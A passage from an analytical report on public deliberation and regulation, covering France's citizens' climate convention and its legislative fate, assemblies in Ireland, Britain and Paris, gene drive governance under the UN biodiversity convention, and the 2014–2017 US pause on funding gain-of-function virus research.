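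A governance committee, led by Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana from two think tanks, randomly assigned the members to five groups, on housing, work and production, transport, food, and consumption. These topics covered how people use energy but largely left out how France produces it, including the future of its nuclear plants. That is a big omission for a body asked to plan a 40 percent cut in emissions.

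The groups questioned experts and drafted ideas. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the drafts, 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six lawyers rewrote them in legal language. The members revised the results at the next session. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier citizens' assembly with its own legal drafters. A transport strike and the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the last session by four months, and the cost rose from a planned €4.5 million to €6.7 million.

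On the final weekend the members voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks. They rejected only one block, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours. Support for the other blocks ranged from 85 to 100 percent, except for a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometers an hour, which got 60 percent. The high figures overstate the agreement, because members could not reject a single measure without rejecting its whole block, heard the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and had each worked on only about a fifth of the measures.

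### What the members learned, and what nobody told them

The climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte spoke at the first session, and many members later said publicly that the introductory talks had radically changed their attitude to climate change. In a survey at the last session, 92 percent of respondents named outside experts among their most important sources, but only 65 people responded. Both the public statements and the survey answers are self-reports.

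The observers criticized how the organizers handled expertise. The organizers did not always explain why they had invited a speaker or distinguish academics from campaigners. Speakers who disagreed took turns, whereas the two camps in South Korea had challenged each other's evidence. Some advisers pushed for certain measures or dismissed others. The proposals on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected expert opinion, but those on speed limits and the food industry departed from what most experts had suggested. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members remained responsible for the result, which seems fair given how often they resisted the people steering them.

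The members' most striking act of resistance concerned the carbon tax. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. During the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion among economists, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failings. One cited the researchers' questionnaire as proof of a hidden agenda. The researchers reread it, agreed that some questions could seem biased, and reworded them. The convention never returned to the subject. By the last session, 57 percent of those voting wanted to wait five years before even discussing an increase. The members had shown their independence, but they had also dropped one of the main policies economists recommend without hearing the full argument.

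The members never learned whether their proposals would meet the target. The technical advisers rated the effect of each block on a scale from low to high, but did not estimate the combined effect, and they delivered the ratings only days before the final vote. They put the cost of the whole package at around €6 billion a year. Giraudet and colleagues acknowledge that the convention may not have had the resources for a full emissions estimate. Even so, the convention only partly passes the second test, because its members knew a good deal about individual measures but very little about the question Macron had put to them.

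### Three refusals and a rewritten bill

On June 29, 2020, eight days after receiving the report, Macron met the members at the Élysée Palace. He accepted 146 proposals and used what he called three "jokers" to refuse the others:

- A new line in the preamble to the constitution, which he said would put nature above all other freedoms. The members had backed it by 76 percent, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*.
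- A 4 percent tax on company dividends, which he said would make France less competitive.
- The lower motorway speed limit. He said he had made a similar mistake before, meaning the limit that had angered the yellow vests.

CESE's record of the promise did not mention any jokers. The ministries' later changes to the proposals were less visible but had a greater effect. Ministries reworked some proposals into one large bill and dealt with others through decrees and budgets. They met with members several times during this process, but *What went wrong with the French climate convention* reports that many recommendations disappeared or were weakened in talks that also included lobbyists.

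The government sent the bill to parliament in February 2021. It estimated that the measures would deliver between half and two-thirds of the intended cut in emissions, and the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, suggested that the true figure was lower. These estimates cover only the government's version. Nobody had made one for the members' package, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the government's changes to it.

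Later that month the members met for an eighth session to grade the result. Natura Sciences reported that they did not give the government's follow-up a pass mark on any of the six families of proposals. The results for the four general questions are below.

| Question to members | Average grade out of 10 |
|---|---|
| How do you feel about the government's follow-up? | 3.3 |
| Does the follow-up allow France to reach the target fairly? | 2.5 |
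| Did the convention help to limit climate change in France? | 6.0 |
| Can citizens' assemblies improve democratic life? | 7.6 |

About 20 people gave the government zero on many questions, regardless of how well the advisers thought it had done, so some were probably voting in protest. Protest votes do not explain the low grade, since removing 20 zeros from the 96 valid ballots on the first question would raise the average to only a little over 4.

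Deputies in the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments before the two houses agreed on a text in July. The law is dated August 22, 2021, almost 23 months after the convention's first session, and many of its provisions still needed decrees to take effect. The convention had finished its work in under nine months, but its proposals were not binding until ministers or parliament acted on them. As a binding decision, the convention therefore fails the third test by a wide margin.

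### The referendum that failed and the ones the members refused

Macron agreed to hold a referendum on one proposal. The members had voted, with 85 percent in favor, to amend Article 1 of the constitution to say that the Republic "guarantees the preservation of biodiversity, the environment and the fight against climate change". A change of this kind can go to voters only after both houses of parliament have passed the same wording. The Senate rejected the word "guarantees" because it feared the legal consequences, and the government dropped the plan in July 2021.

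A referendum on an ordinary law was easier to arrange, and the prime minister had invited the members to say which measures should go to one. Several organizers more or less openly encouraged them to choose some measures. The members asked for one referendum, on a law making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. But 60 to 80 percent of them voted against sending their technical measures to the voters. Some thought the public would be less well informed than they were, or would just vote for or against Macron. Others dreaded having to campaign.

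The members may have given up their best chance of seeing their proposals adopted. In surveys that Giraudet and colleagues ran in 2020, each measure proposed for a referendum had the support of at least 65 percent of the public. But Macron would have had to agree to hold the vote, and support could have fallen during a campaign. In the same surveys, only about three in ten people trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate well on complex issues. The members' main argument was that people who had not attended the sessions could not judge the proposals, but if so, it is hard to see why those people should accept the proposals on the authority of 150 strangers.

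### One proposal from draft to law

Under Proposal C1.1, every consumer product and service would carry a carbon score so that shoppers could compare their effects on the climate. In its bill, the government turned this into a label for environmental impact in general. Two of the convention's advisers reviewed the change for the eighth session in the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021). They saw merit in the change because a label that showed only carbon could favor products that damaged the environment in other ways.

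The timetable weakened the proposal more. Under the 2021 law, the label becomes compulsory only for types of goods that the government names by decree, after trials of up to five years. Clothing came first, but its scheme was still voluntary for brands when it took effect in October 2025.

C1.1 counts as adopted if the law only had to contain the idea, as modified if the law is compared with the members' text, and as not implemented if shoppers had to find a score on every product in 2021.

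### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the share of proposals France adopted range from under a third to over four-fifths. The lowest comes from Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021), which found 46 proposals in the climate bill, 17 of them only in part. Three other counts separate the proposals adopted intact from the rest.

| Source | What it counted | Unchanged | Modified or partial | Total |
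|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | The bill sent to parliament, plus government measures | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Carbone 4, a climate consultancy | The outcome around the time of the 2021 law | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 83% (123) |
| Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* | The longer-term effect on policy | 20% | 51% | 71% |

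The counts differ partly because people looked in different places. The IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* notes that the government used several instruments besides the climate law. A count based on the bill alone will therefore be low. Some decrees also came later.

Most of the disagreement between the counts comes from the word "partial". The three sources in the table nearly agree on how few proposals survived unchanged, but their figures for modified ones run from 37 to 70 percent. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* shows how generous the label could be. It lists 12 measures that the government considered wholly or partly done, although they should have been in the 2021 budget and were not. One was support for compostable packaging. The government answered that it had set aside €80 million to help local authorities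 deal with organic waste, which is related but not what the members had asked for.

Every count also gives each proposal equal weight, so a proposal for better consumer information counts as much as one for compulsory building renovation. A government could therefore adopt most of the proposals and still miss most of the emissions cuts.

The 2025 study by Averchenkova and colleagues is probably the best guide to the convention's lasting influence, because it allowed time for slower measures. It found more impact than people generally assume, including on ideas outside the established political debate, and found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The political scientist Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, had called the episode a cautionary tale of a state making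 a promise it could not keep. Both judgments can be right, since the convention changed French policy but at most a fifth of its proposals got through without a filter.

### Ireland and Britain

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered a narrower question and reached a clearer result. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 to consider the constitution's Eighth Amendment, which gave a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life and so banned almost all abortions. They voted by a large majority to change it, and 64 percent favored allowing abortion for any reason. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) contrasts this formal step with looser arrangements elsewhere. On May 25, 2018, voters repealed the amendment by 66 to 34 percent.

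The Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French convention. But only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, so once politicians accepted the assembly's advice, voters had to make the binding decision. That vote came about a year and a half after the assembly took up the subject, so even this much-admired case fails the twelve-month test. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums that followed Irish assemblies, and in one of them voters rejected the assembly's recommendation.

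Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider a broad question: how Britain should reach its legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050. The organizers chose its 108 members to match the public in age, background and attitudes to climate change. The assembly met from January to May 2020 and reported that September. The committees could press ministers for an answer but could not make policy. The government had neither asked for the advice nor promised to act on it, so it could treat the report like any other submission. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) compared the British and French assemblies and argued that such bodies need robust rules and a public debate that reaches all parts of society.

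These three cases suggest that the breadth of the question and the route to a binding result mattered more than the quality of the discussion. France's convention spent more than any earlier climate assembly and had its own lawyers, yet its members got much less of what they asked for than Ireland's did. The comparison is rough because Ireland's public was also ready for change, which no procedure can guarantee.

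The claim is wrong in one respect, because good drafting did help in France, where the more detailed proposals fared better. The members also partly chose the route their proposals took. They could have asked for referendums on their technical measures but decided against it after a heated debate.

### A narrower question in France

France's next national convention, also organized by CESE, helps separate the effect of a broad question from that of a slow route. Between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 people chosen by lottery considered whether French rules on the end of life were adequate. About three-quarters favored allowing some form of assistance in dying, under conditions.

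Macron took up the idea, but he dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024 before it had finished with the first bill. The Senate rejected the next bill three times. On July 15, 2026, the Assembly overrode the Senate by 291 votes to 241, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August with three reservations, and Macron signed it on August 18. The law still needs decrees and is meant to apply from early 2027, according to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026).

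The law allows adults with a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage to ask a doctor for a lethal substance if their suffering resists treatment or is unbearable to them. Patients must normally take it themselves. This is recognizably what the end-of-life convention recommended, whereas the climate convention's 149 proposals could not be reconstructed from the climate law. A narrow question seems to have helped the advice survive, but the law still took three years and eight months from the convention's first session. An unrelated election took up some of that time. Parliament spent the rest debating a question of life and death on which it was closely divided, and it is not obvious that a body chosen by lottery should be able to cut such a debate short.

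The city of Paris has tried to set out in advance how residents' proposals can become law. Since 2021 it has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lottery, who can draft a "citizen bill" of municipal rules for the city council to vote on. The council passed the first one, on homelessness, in July 2024. As in Cambridge, a local council could act on the advice without waiting for a national parliament, but only within the city's powers, which would not have covered most of the climate convention's proposals.

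## Gene drives at the UN biodiversity convention, 2016–2026

The assemblies in France, Ireland and Britain advised on national laws, but a gene drive can cross borders. It is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers want to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. Others hope to use them to rid islands of invasive rodents that eat seabirds' eggs and chicks.

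In 2016 campaigners asked for a moratorium on gene drive releases under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that now has 196 parties. The parties have never agreed to a moratorium or endorsed a release. By late 2026 nobody had released a gene drive organism into the wild.

### From 1 percent to nearly all

An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each offspring. If a mosquito with one altered copy has 100 offspring with a wild mate, about 50 inherit the alteration. An engineered gene drive includes the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all 100 offspring inherit it.

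Suppose a release brings the drive to 1 percent of the gene copies in a population. If the drive never fails to copy itself, only animals with two ordinary copies can pass on an ordinary one. With random mating, the share of ordinary copies is squared each generation. It falls from 0.99 to 0.98, then to 0.96, and soon drops much faster.

| Generation | Ordinary gene, share of copies | Gene drive, share of copies |
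|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Real drives do less well because cells sometimes rejoin the cut ends without copying the drive. This can leave a site that CRISPR can no longer cut, and natural selection favors animals with such resistance if the drive harms its carriers. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London largely avoided this problem by targeting a gene that can hardly change without making mosquitoes infertile. Their drive sterilized females and wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Malaria mosquitoes can go through that many generations in about a year.

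Borders would not stop gene-drive mosquitoes. Researchers who caught mosquitoes high above the Sahel estimated that the insects can ride the wind for up to 300 kilometers in a night. The Cartagena Protocol, a supplement to the biodiversity convention, requires a country's agreement before anyone ships a living modified organism there for release. If the organism is likely to fly across the border by itself, the neighboring country is entitled to a warning but cannot veto the release.

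### A moratorium refused, with conditions

More than 160 organizations backed the call for a moratorium at the convention's conference in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016, but the parties rejected it. In their decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, they repeated an earlier appeal for risk assessment before release and noted that it "can also apply to some" organisms containing gene drives, but they made no new commitments. ETC Group and Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned for the moratorium, still counted the gene drive text among the conference's "positive decisions" in their joint press release. They were more critical of a separate decision under the Cartagena Protocol, in which the parties blocked new guidance on risk assessment and closed the expert group that could have written it.

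Two years later, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, the parties went further. They called on governments to "only consider introducing" gene drive organisms into the environment, even for experiments, under three conditions:

- Someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimize harm, "as appropriate".
- Where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected "is sought or obtained", in accordance with national circumstances and legislation.

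Because of the word "or", a developer can meet the third condition by seeking a village's consent, even if the village refuses, so the condition does not amount to a local veto. A government can also decide that consent was not appropriate, or that its own law does not require it.

People at the conference disagreed about whether the text they had agreed was a moratorium. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that participants saw it as one, and quoted Jim Thomas of ETC Group saying that it let local communities "step on the brakes". But Guy Kastler of the peasants' movement La Via Campesina complained that the UN "should have decided a clear moratorium", according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018). Researchers could point out that the parties had again declined to ban releases, and that responsible developers already planned to meet the conditions.

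### How 196 parties agree on a sentence

The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they adopt a text only when nobody objects. Because one government can block a sentence, negotiators have a strong reason to find wording that every side can accept. They put disputed words in square brackets, then delete the words, soften the verb, or add a qualifier such as "where appropriate".

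Negotiators used the same method on other subjects at the conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. *CBD-COP17* (2026), from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Greens, says the Armenian presidency drew up compromises after ministers held closed-door talks. Negotiators dropped a passage on subsidies that harm nature and encouraged countries to pursue an existing target on such subsidies according to national circumstances. When nobody objected, the president declared the texts adopted, to applause. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that Kenya's delegates said the deal on finance had "no major winner or loser".

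The precautionary approach in the 2018 decision can be used to argue either for or against gene drives. The decision's footnote points to the 2016 decision, which reaffirms two older ones that refer to the convention's preamble and its article on impact assessment. Under the preamble, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against a serious threat to biodiversity. Opponents of gene drives take the threat to be the engineered organism. A conservationist trying to save seabirds from rats could say that the rats are the threat and the gene drive is the measure. The texts can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether wrongly releasing a gene drive would be worse than wrongly withholding one.

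This kind of agreement has some use because it keeps opponents in the same process and lets a government that wants to refuse a release cite the 2018 conditions. But a regulator who receives an application must approve or reject it, and the parties left that decision to each country.

### Six years to write voluntary guidance

The convention's expert work took place in online forums and small expert groups. Governments, scientists, companies and campaigners posted comments in the forums over several weeks. The expert groups, made up mostly of people nominated by governments, then drew on the comments to write reports. Anyone could take part in the forums, which favored those who could organize. Campaign groups did so, but with less money than the Gates Foundation, a major funder of gene drive research. Emails that campaigners obtained in 2017 showed that the foundation had paid a public relations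 firm $1.6 million for work that included coordinating sympathetic scientists in a forum.

In 2018 the parties set up an expert group on risk assessment, and GMWatch (2018), a website critical of genetic engineering, predicted that waiting for guidance might itself act as a brake. The parties did not ask a group to write the guidance until December 2022. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Position Paper on CBD additional voluntary guidance materials* (2024) traces the guidance to that decision. The experts finished their draft on March 1, 2024, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024). The parties welcomed it that November at their conference in Cali, Colombia.

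Drafting the guidance took less than 15 months from the mandate. Most of the six years went to deciding whether to have guidance and then waiting for conferences that normally meet every two years. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports the research, called the Cali outcome a "turning point". The guidance is voluntary, but a regulator in a country with few specialists may well find it useful.

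A separate expert group had the broader task of anticipating developments in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. In October 2023 its members chose 17 trends, marked five for closer assessment, and recommended further study. One of the five was gene drives against disease carriers and invasive species. The researchers' network objected that this would mean years of assessment "without a clear methodology or agreement on critical concepts". The network had an interest in objecting, but its complaint had some basis. In May 2026, ten years after the parties acknowledged a working definition of synthetic biology, members of a successor group were still unsure which applications it covered (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026).

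### The October 2026 conference

Governments met in Nairobi in late July and August to prepare a decision for the meeting in Yerevan, but could not agree whether the expert work should continue. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted a new expert group. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it, and Panama's delegates said such groups were neither useful nor a responsible use of resources. This account comes from Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) in *CBD*. They write for Third World Network, a campaign group that favors more assessment.

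The draft they sent to the conference, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), included one bracketed paragraph that would establish the group and an alternative that declared it unnecessary. Governments also had not settled whether to "adopt" or merely "take note of" a voluntary plan for training and technology sharing. They did agree on a review of everything the convention had done on synthetic biology since 2010, to be ready for the conference after the one in 2028.

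On October 31, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity announced that the parties had adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms (*UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the terms. Neither it nor the operative paragraphs of the Nairobi draft mention gene drives, though the draft proposed artificial intelligence and conservation as possible topics for a new group. Money dominated the conference, and Carbon Brief covered the formal negotiations under ten headings, none of them about synthetic biology. Gene drives, which had divided the parties at Cancún, had become a small part of a broader dispute over whether to keep assessing new biotechnology at all.

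### What the American experts advised

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had given a much clearer answer in *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, published in June 2016, six months before the Cancún meeting. NIH and its associated foundation had asked the committee to review the science and advise on how to conduct the research responsibly. The committee's sixteen members, who included biologists, ethicists and risk specialists, worked for about a year.

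*Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a 2016 report from the US National Academies, concluded that there was not enough evidence to support releasing gene drive organisms, but that the possible benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. It recommended moving from the laboratory to confined field tests and then to staged releases, with a check before each step. It also recommended that developers estimate the probability of particular ecological harms and involve the affected communities early enough for their views to change the plan.

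The field trial was the weak point because, unlike a drug trial, which can stop with its last patient, a trial of a self-spreading drive may have no end. Charleston Noble and colleagues modeled this in 2018 and found that releasing a small number of animals would often be enough for a drive to invade the local population and then others connected to it by occasional migrants. Resistance would slow the drive but usually not prevent the invasion. They warned that drives released in the trials the committee had tentatively endorsed could spread beyond the trial sites. Responses include designing drives that fade after some generations and starting trials on a remote island.

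The committee had no authority to enforce its advice, and Congress passed no law in response. Funders did take up the advice. In 2017 a group that included the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust published principles for the research they supported, covering safety, openness and public engagement. In 2024 NIH added gene drives to the laboratory guidelines it first issued after Asilomar, and set minimum containment for them. That rule binds institutions that take NIH money, but it came eight years after the advice and covers laboratory research, not the release of modified organisms.

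### Burkina Faso stops a project

Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, followed the staged approach in Burkina Faso. In 2019 it released several thousand genetically modified male mosquitoes, which were sterile and contained no gene drive, near the village of Bana. The consortium wanted to gain experience with a release and with the regulators and villagers before trying anything that could spread.

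On August 11, 2025, the team released a second strain at Souroukoudingan. These males were fertile and fathered mostly sons. Like the first strain, they had no gene drive, so the genetic change would die out. The national biosafety agency had authorized the release, and the village had agreed to it. On August 22, the military government suspended all of Target Malaria's work in the country and ordered its samples destroyed.

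The project had roughly met the 2018 conditions, with an organism much less risky than the ones they were written for, but it lost its permission within two weeks. Burkinabè civil society groups had opposed it for years, and hostile claims about it had circulated online. Officials cited no new scientific finding. A government is entitled to refuse a technology on other grounds, such as distrust of foreign funders or a different view of acceptable risk, but this one overrode its own regulator and a consenting village without a public inquiry. The decision took effect at once, and its effect was larger and faster than that of anything the parties to the convention agreed in ten years.

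### Mice on two islands

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who in 2014 first described how to build gene drives with CRISPR, consulted Massachusetts residents before he had anything to release. Ticks often pick up the Lyme disease bacterium from white-footed mice. In 2016 Esvelt proposed to people on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard that his group at MIT engineer mice immune to it. Residents formed a steering committee on each island, and Esvelt promised not to proceed without the communities' support.

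The resulting plan uses no gene drive, and residents preferred the mice to contain only DNA from their own species. Without a drive, a gene stays at roughly the share its carriers had at release, so the team would have to release about as many engineered mice as there are wild ones to bring it to half of all copies. The advantage is that the change would be unlikely to spread far beyond the islands. A first trial would take place on a smaller island with few or no inhabitants.

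These consultations influenced the technology, unlike the UN negotiations, because they took place while the design could still change. It was also fairly clear whom to consult, because the people who would live with the mice were on islands. Mosquitoes in the Sahel have no such natural boundary. The residents' power depended on Esvelt's promise, and state and federal regulators would still have to approve any release. By 2025, nine years after the first meetings, the group had not released any mice, largely because white-footed mice are hard to engineer.

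### The conservation union votes

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, conservation groups and indigenous peoples' organizations, can decide by vote, which the convention's parties cannot. A motion needs separate majorities among the governments and the other members. In October 2025, at IUCN's congress in Abu Dhabi, members rejected the motion *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* and adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favors judging each case separately, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reported.

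This time both sides agreed on who had won. GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), a report by the campaign group Beyond GM, called the result a win for biotech lobbyists and a loss for nature. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the result but cautioned in its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) that the policy was "not a blanket endorsement". The vote produced a clear answer, but it came nine years after members first asked for a policy in 2016. The policy does not bind any government. It matters mainly to conservation groups that would have hesitated to work on gene drives under a moratorium from their own union.

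### No decision passes all three tests

The convention's decisions are not binding, since the parties "call upon" governments and cannot punish those who ignore them. The United States, home to much of the research, never joined. The decisions were partly informed by technical knowledge, and the risk assessment guidance was more so, but neither was quick. The Academies' committee was well informed and nearly quick enough, but it could only advise. Burkina Faso's order was immediate and binding, but it came from a ministry rather than a deliberative body and had no published technical case behind it. Residents of the islands were well informed, but they had only a promise to rely on, and their consultation took years.

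Even so, no gene drive organism has escaped or been released in the decade since Cancún, mostly because the technology was not ready. Through 2025 no developer was publicly known to have asked a national regulator to permit a release, so no regulator had had to refuse. In mice the copying step worked poorly when researchers first tried it, and only in females. Target Malaria had spent years on strains without a drive. Campaigners might credit the pressure they applied, but if the convention had been the main obstacle, one would expect finished organisms to be waiting for approval, or developers to be moving to countries outside it.

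Yet the Imperial mosquitoes had been eliminating caged populations since 2018, and a reckless group with a similar strain could have released it. Caution among researchers and funders, laboratory containment and the staged approach helped prevent that. The staged approach also added years, because Target Malaria first worked with sterile males that were never meant to control malaria. Governance caused this delay, though funders, regulators and the scientists themselves contributed more to it than the UN did.

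A mosquito drive that works outdoors would properly test this arrangement. One government could then lawfully approve a release whose effects its neighbors could not keep out. Those neighbors would have the right to be notified and voluntary guidance for assessing the risk. Once such a drive worked, delaying its release might also lead to malaria deaths that an earlier release would have prevented.

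## The American pause on funding risky virus research, 2014–2017

While gene drive regulators were still waiting for a first application, the American government already had to decide whether to pay for research that could make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for such work on influenza and two other respiratory viruses. It expected to have a permanent policy within a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

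Scientists call this gain-of-function research, although the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes worry nobody. Supporters of the disputed experiments argue that viruses evolve anyway, so it helps to know in advance which changes to watch for. Critics reply that a virus could escape from a laboratory and start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that safer methods can answer most of the useful questions. People everywhere would share the risk of an escape, including those in countries with no say in the funding.

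### The researchers pause first

The dispute began over two papers by two teams that had produced forms of a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals through the air. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal expert commission, whether journals should publish the details. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted about a year (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

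The discussion about publication moved quickly. At a World Health Organization technical consultation in February, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The board reviewed the revised papers on March 29 and 30 (NSABB, 2012) and recommended publishing them in full. But the researchers resumed their work in 2013 before anyone had settled whether governments should pay for more work of this kind.

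### What stopped in October 2014

Accidents in government laboratories revived the debate over gain-of-function research. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead. In July researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither incident involved such research, but both made it harder to trust assurances that pathogens would not escape.

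On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases that have killed hundreds of people. Research on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless it was expected to have either effect. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

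The pause required work under government contract to stop. Scientists with existing grants were asked to stop voluntarily, according to the U.S. Government's answers to common questions that November. NIH first sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, and the number of affected projects later rose to 21. Officials exempted ten of these case by case, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Other researchers also stopped work because they were unsure whether the pause applied to them.

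### Why nine months became 38

The government had planned the process in two stages, and both overran.

| Stage | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, ending in the board's advice | 6 months | 19 months, to May 2016 |
| Writing and adopting a policy | 3 months | Almost 19 months, to December 2017 |
| Whole process | Under 12 months | 38 months |

The board spent the first six months deciding how to study the problem. It formed two working groups, one to design an assessment of risks and benefits and one to draft recommendations. The contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had no agreed design to work from until May 5, 2015, when members unanimously approved a framework for the assessment (NSABB, 2015). *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the contractor's eight-month study, which had three parts, covering laboratory accidents, deliberate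 misuse and the benefits of the research.

Gryphon compared research on modified viruses with research on their natural counterparts. This avoids a serious gap in the evidence, because nobody keeps complete records of laboratory accidents. If a modified virus would do ten times as much harm as the natural one, and both escape equally often, the modified virus is ten times as risky whatever the accident rate. But a government can't decide whether to accept the risk from that ratio alone, since ten times a negligible risk may still be tolerable. The board also needed an estimate of the absolute risk and a view of how much risk was acceptable.

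It sought help with the second of these from Michael Selgelid, an ethicist at Monash University in Australia, who proposed a framework for making such decisions. The National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016, the second on the board's draft advice (National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research*). The board met in public six times. Anyone could comment, but most participants were scientists, officials or biosafety specialists. Unlike in Cambridge in 1976, no group of residents weighed the evidence and reached its own conclusion.

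NSABB's members adopted their recommendations unanimously on May 24, 2016. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records their main finding, that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need more oversight. This was work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent (able to cause severe disease). The members recommended an additional review of such proposals before anyone funded them. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident.

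The board agreed that some studies should never take place but declined to list them. It preferred principles that reviewers could apply to experiments nobody had yet thought of. It also wanted oversight to cover research in the United States and by American companies abroad, regardless of who paid for it.

Rocco Casagrande, who had led the Gryphon study, told the meeting that the draft's treatment of one type of experiment did not fit well with his team's findings on relative risk. The board had not followed all of the good evidence it had commissioned. Still, few of the bodies in earlier cases had an independent study designed around their own question, and the board's advice clearly counts as technically informed.

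### A review that funders could overrule

The White House issued guidance for federal agencies in January 2017, days before a change of president. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published its own framework on December 19, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. No other department developed a review process in response to the guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

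Under the framework, an agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal it wanted to fund was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, it had to refer the proposal to a group of specialists from across the department. The group assessed the risks, the benefits and whether the laboratory could work safely, then made a recommendation. But *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, points out that this recommendation was not binding. The agency made the final decision, and any safeguards it required became conditions of the grant.

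The framework only partly passes the first test. Agencies had to submit to a review but did not have to follow its advice, and the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the review applied. The pause was more binding than the policy that replaced it, at least for new federal money. The process fails the third test by more than two years, and would have failed even if it had ended with the board's vote.

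By September 2022, almost five years after the framework began, the group had reviewed three proposals. Two were bird flu projects that had been subject to the pause, and in 2018 the group allowed them to continue. It found the third, also on influenza, acceptable with additional safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers revised it to avoid enhancing any pathogen.

Three cases are too few to show whether the review was lenient. Some scientists may have changed or dropped plans because they expected a review, and HHS did not publish how many proposals researchers withdrew after referral. But when Francis Collins, then director of NIH, announced the end of the pause, he told reporters that the new policy was not "a particularly significant change", because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments throughout.

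### The definition and its critics

GAO found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. The department also told the public little about who sat on the review group or how it applied its criteria. The framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development and did not cover privately funded research.

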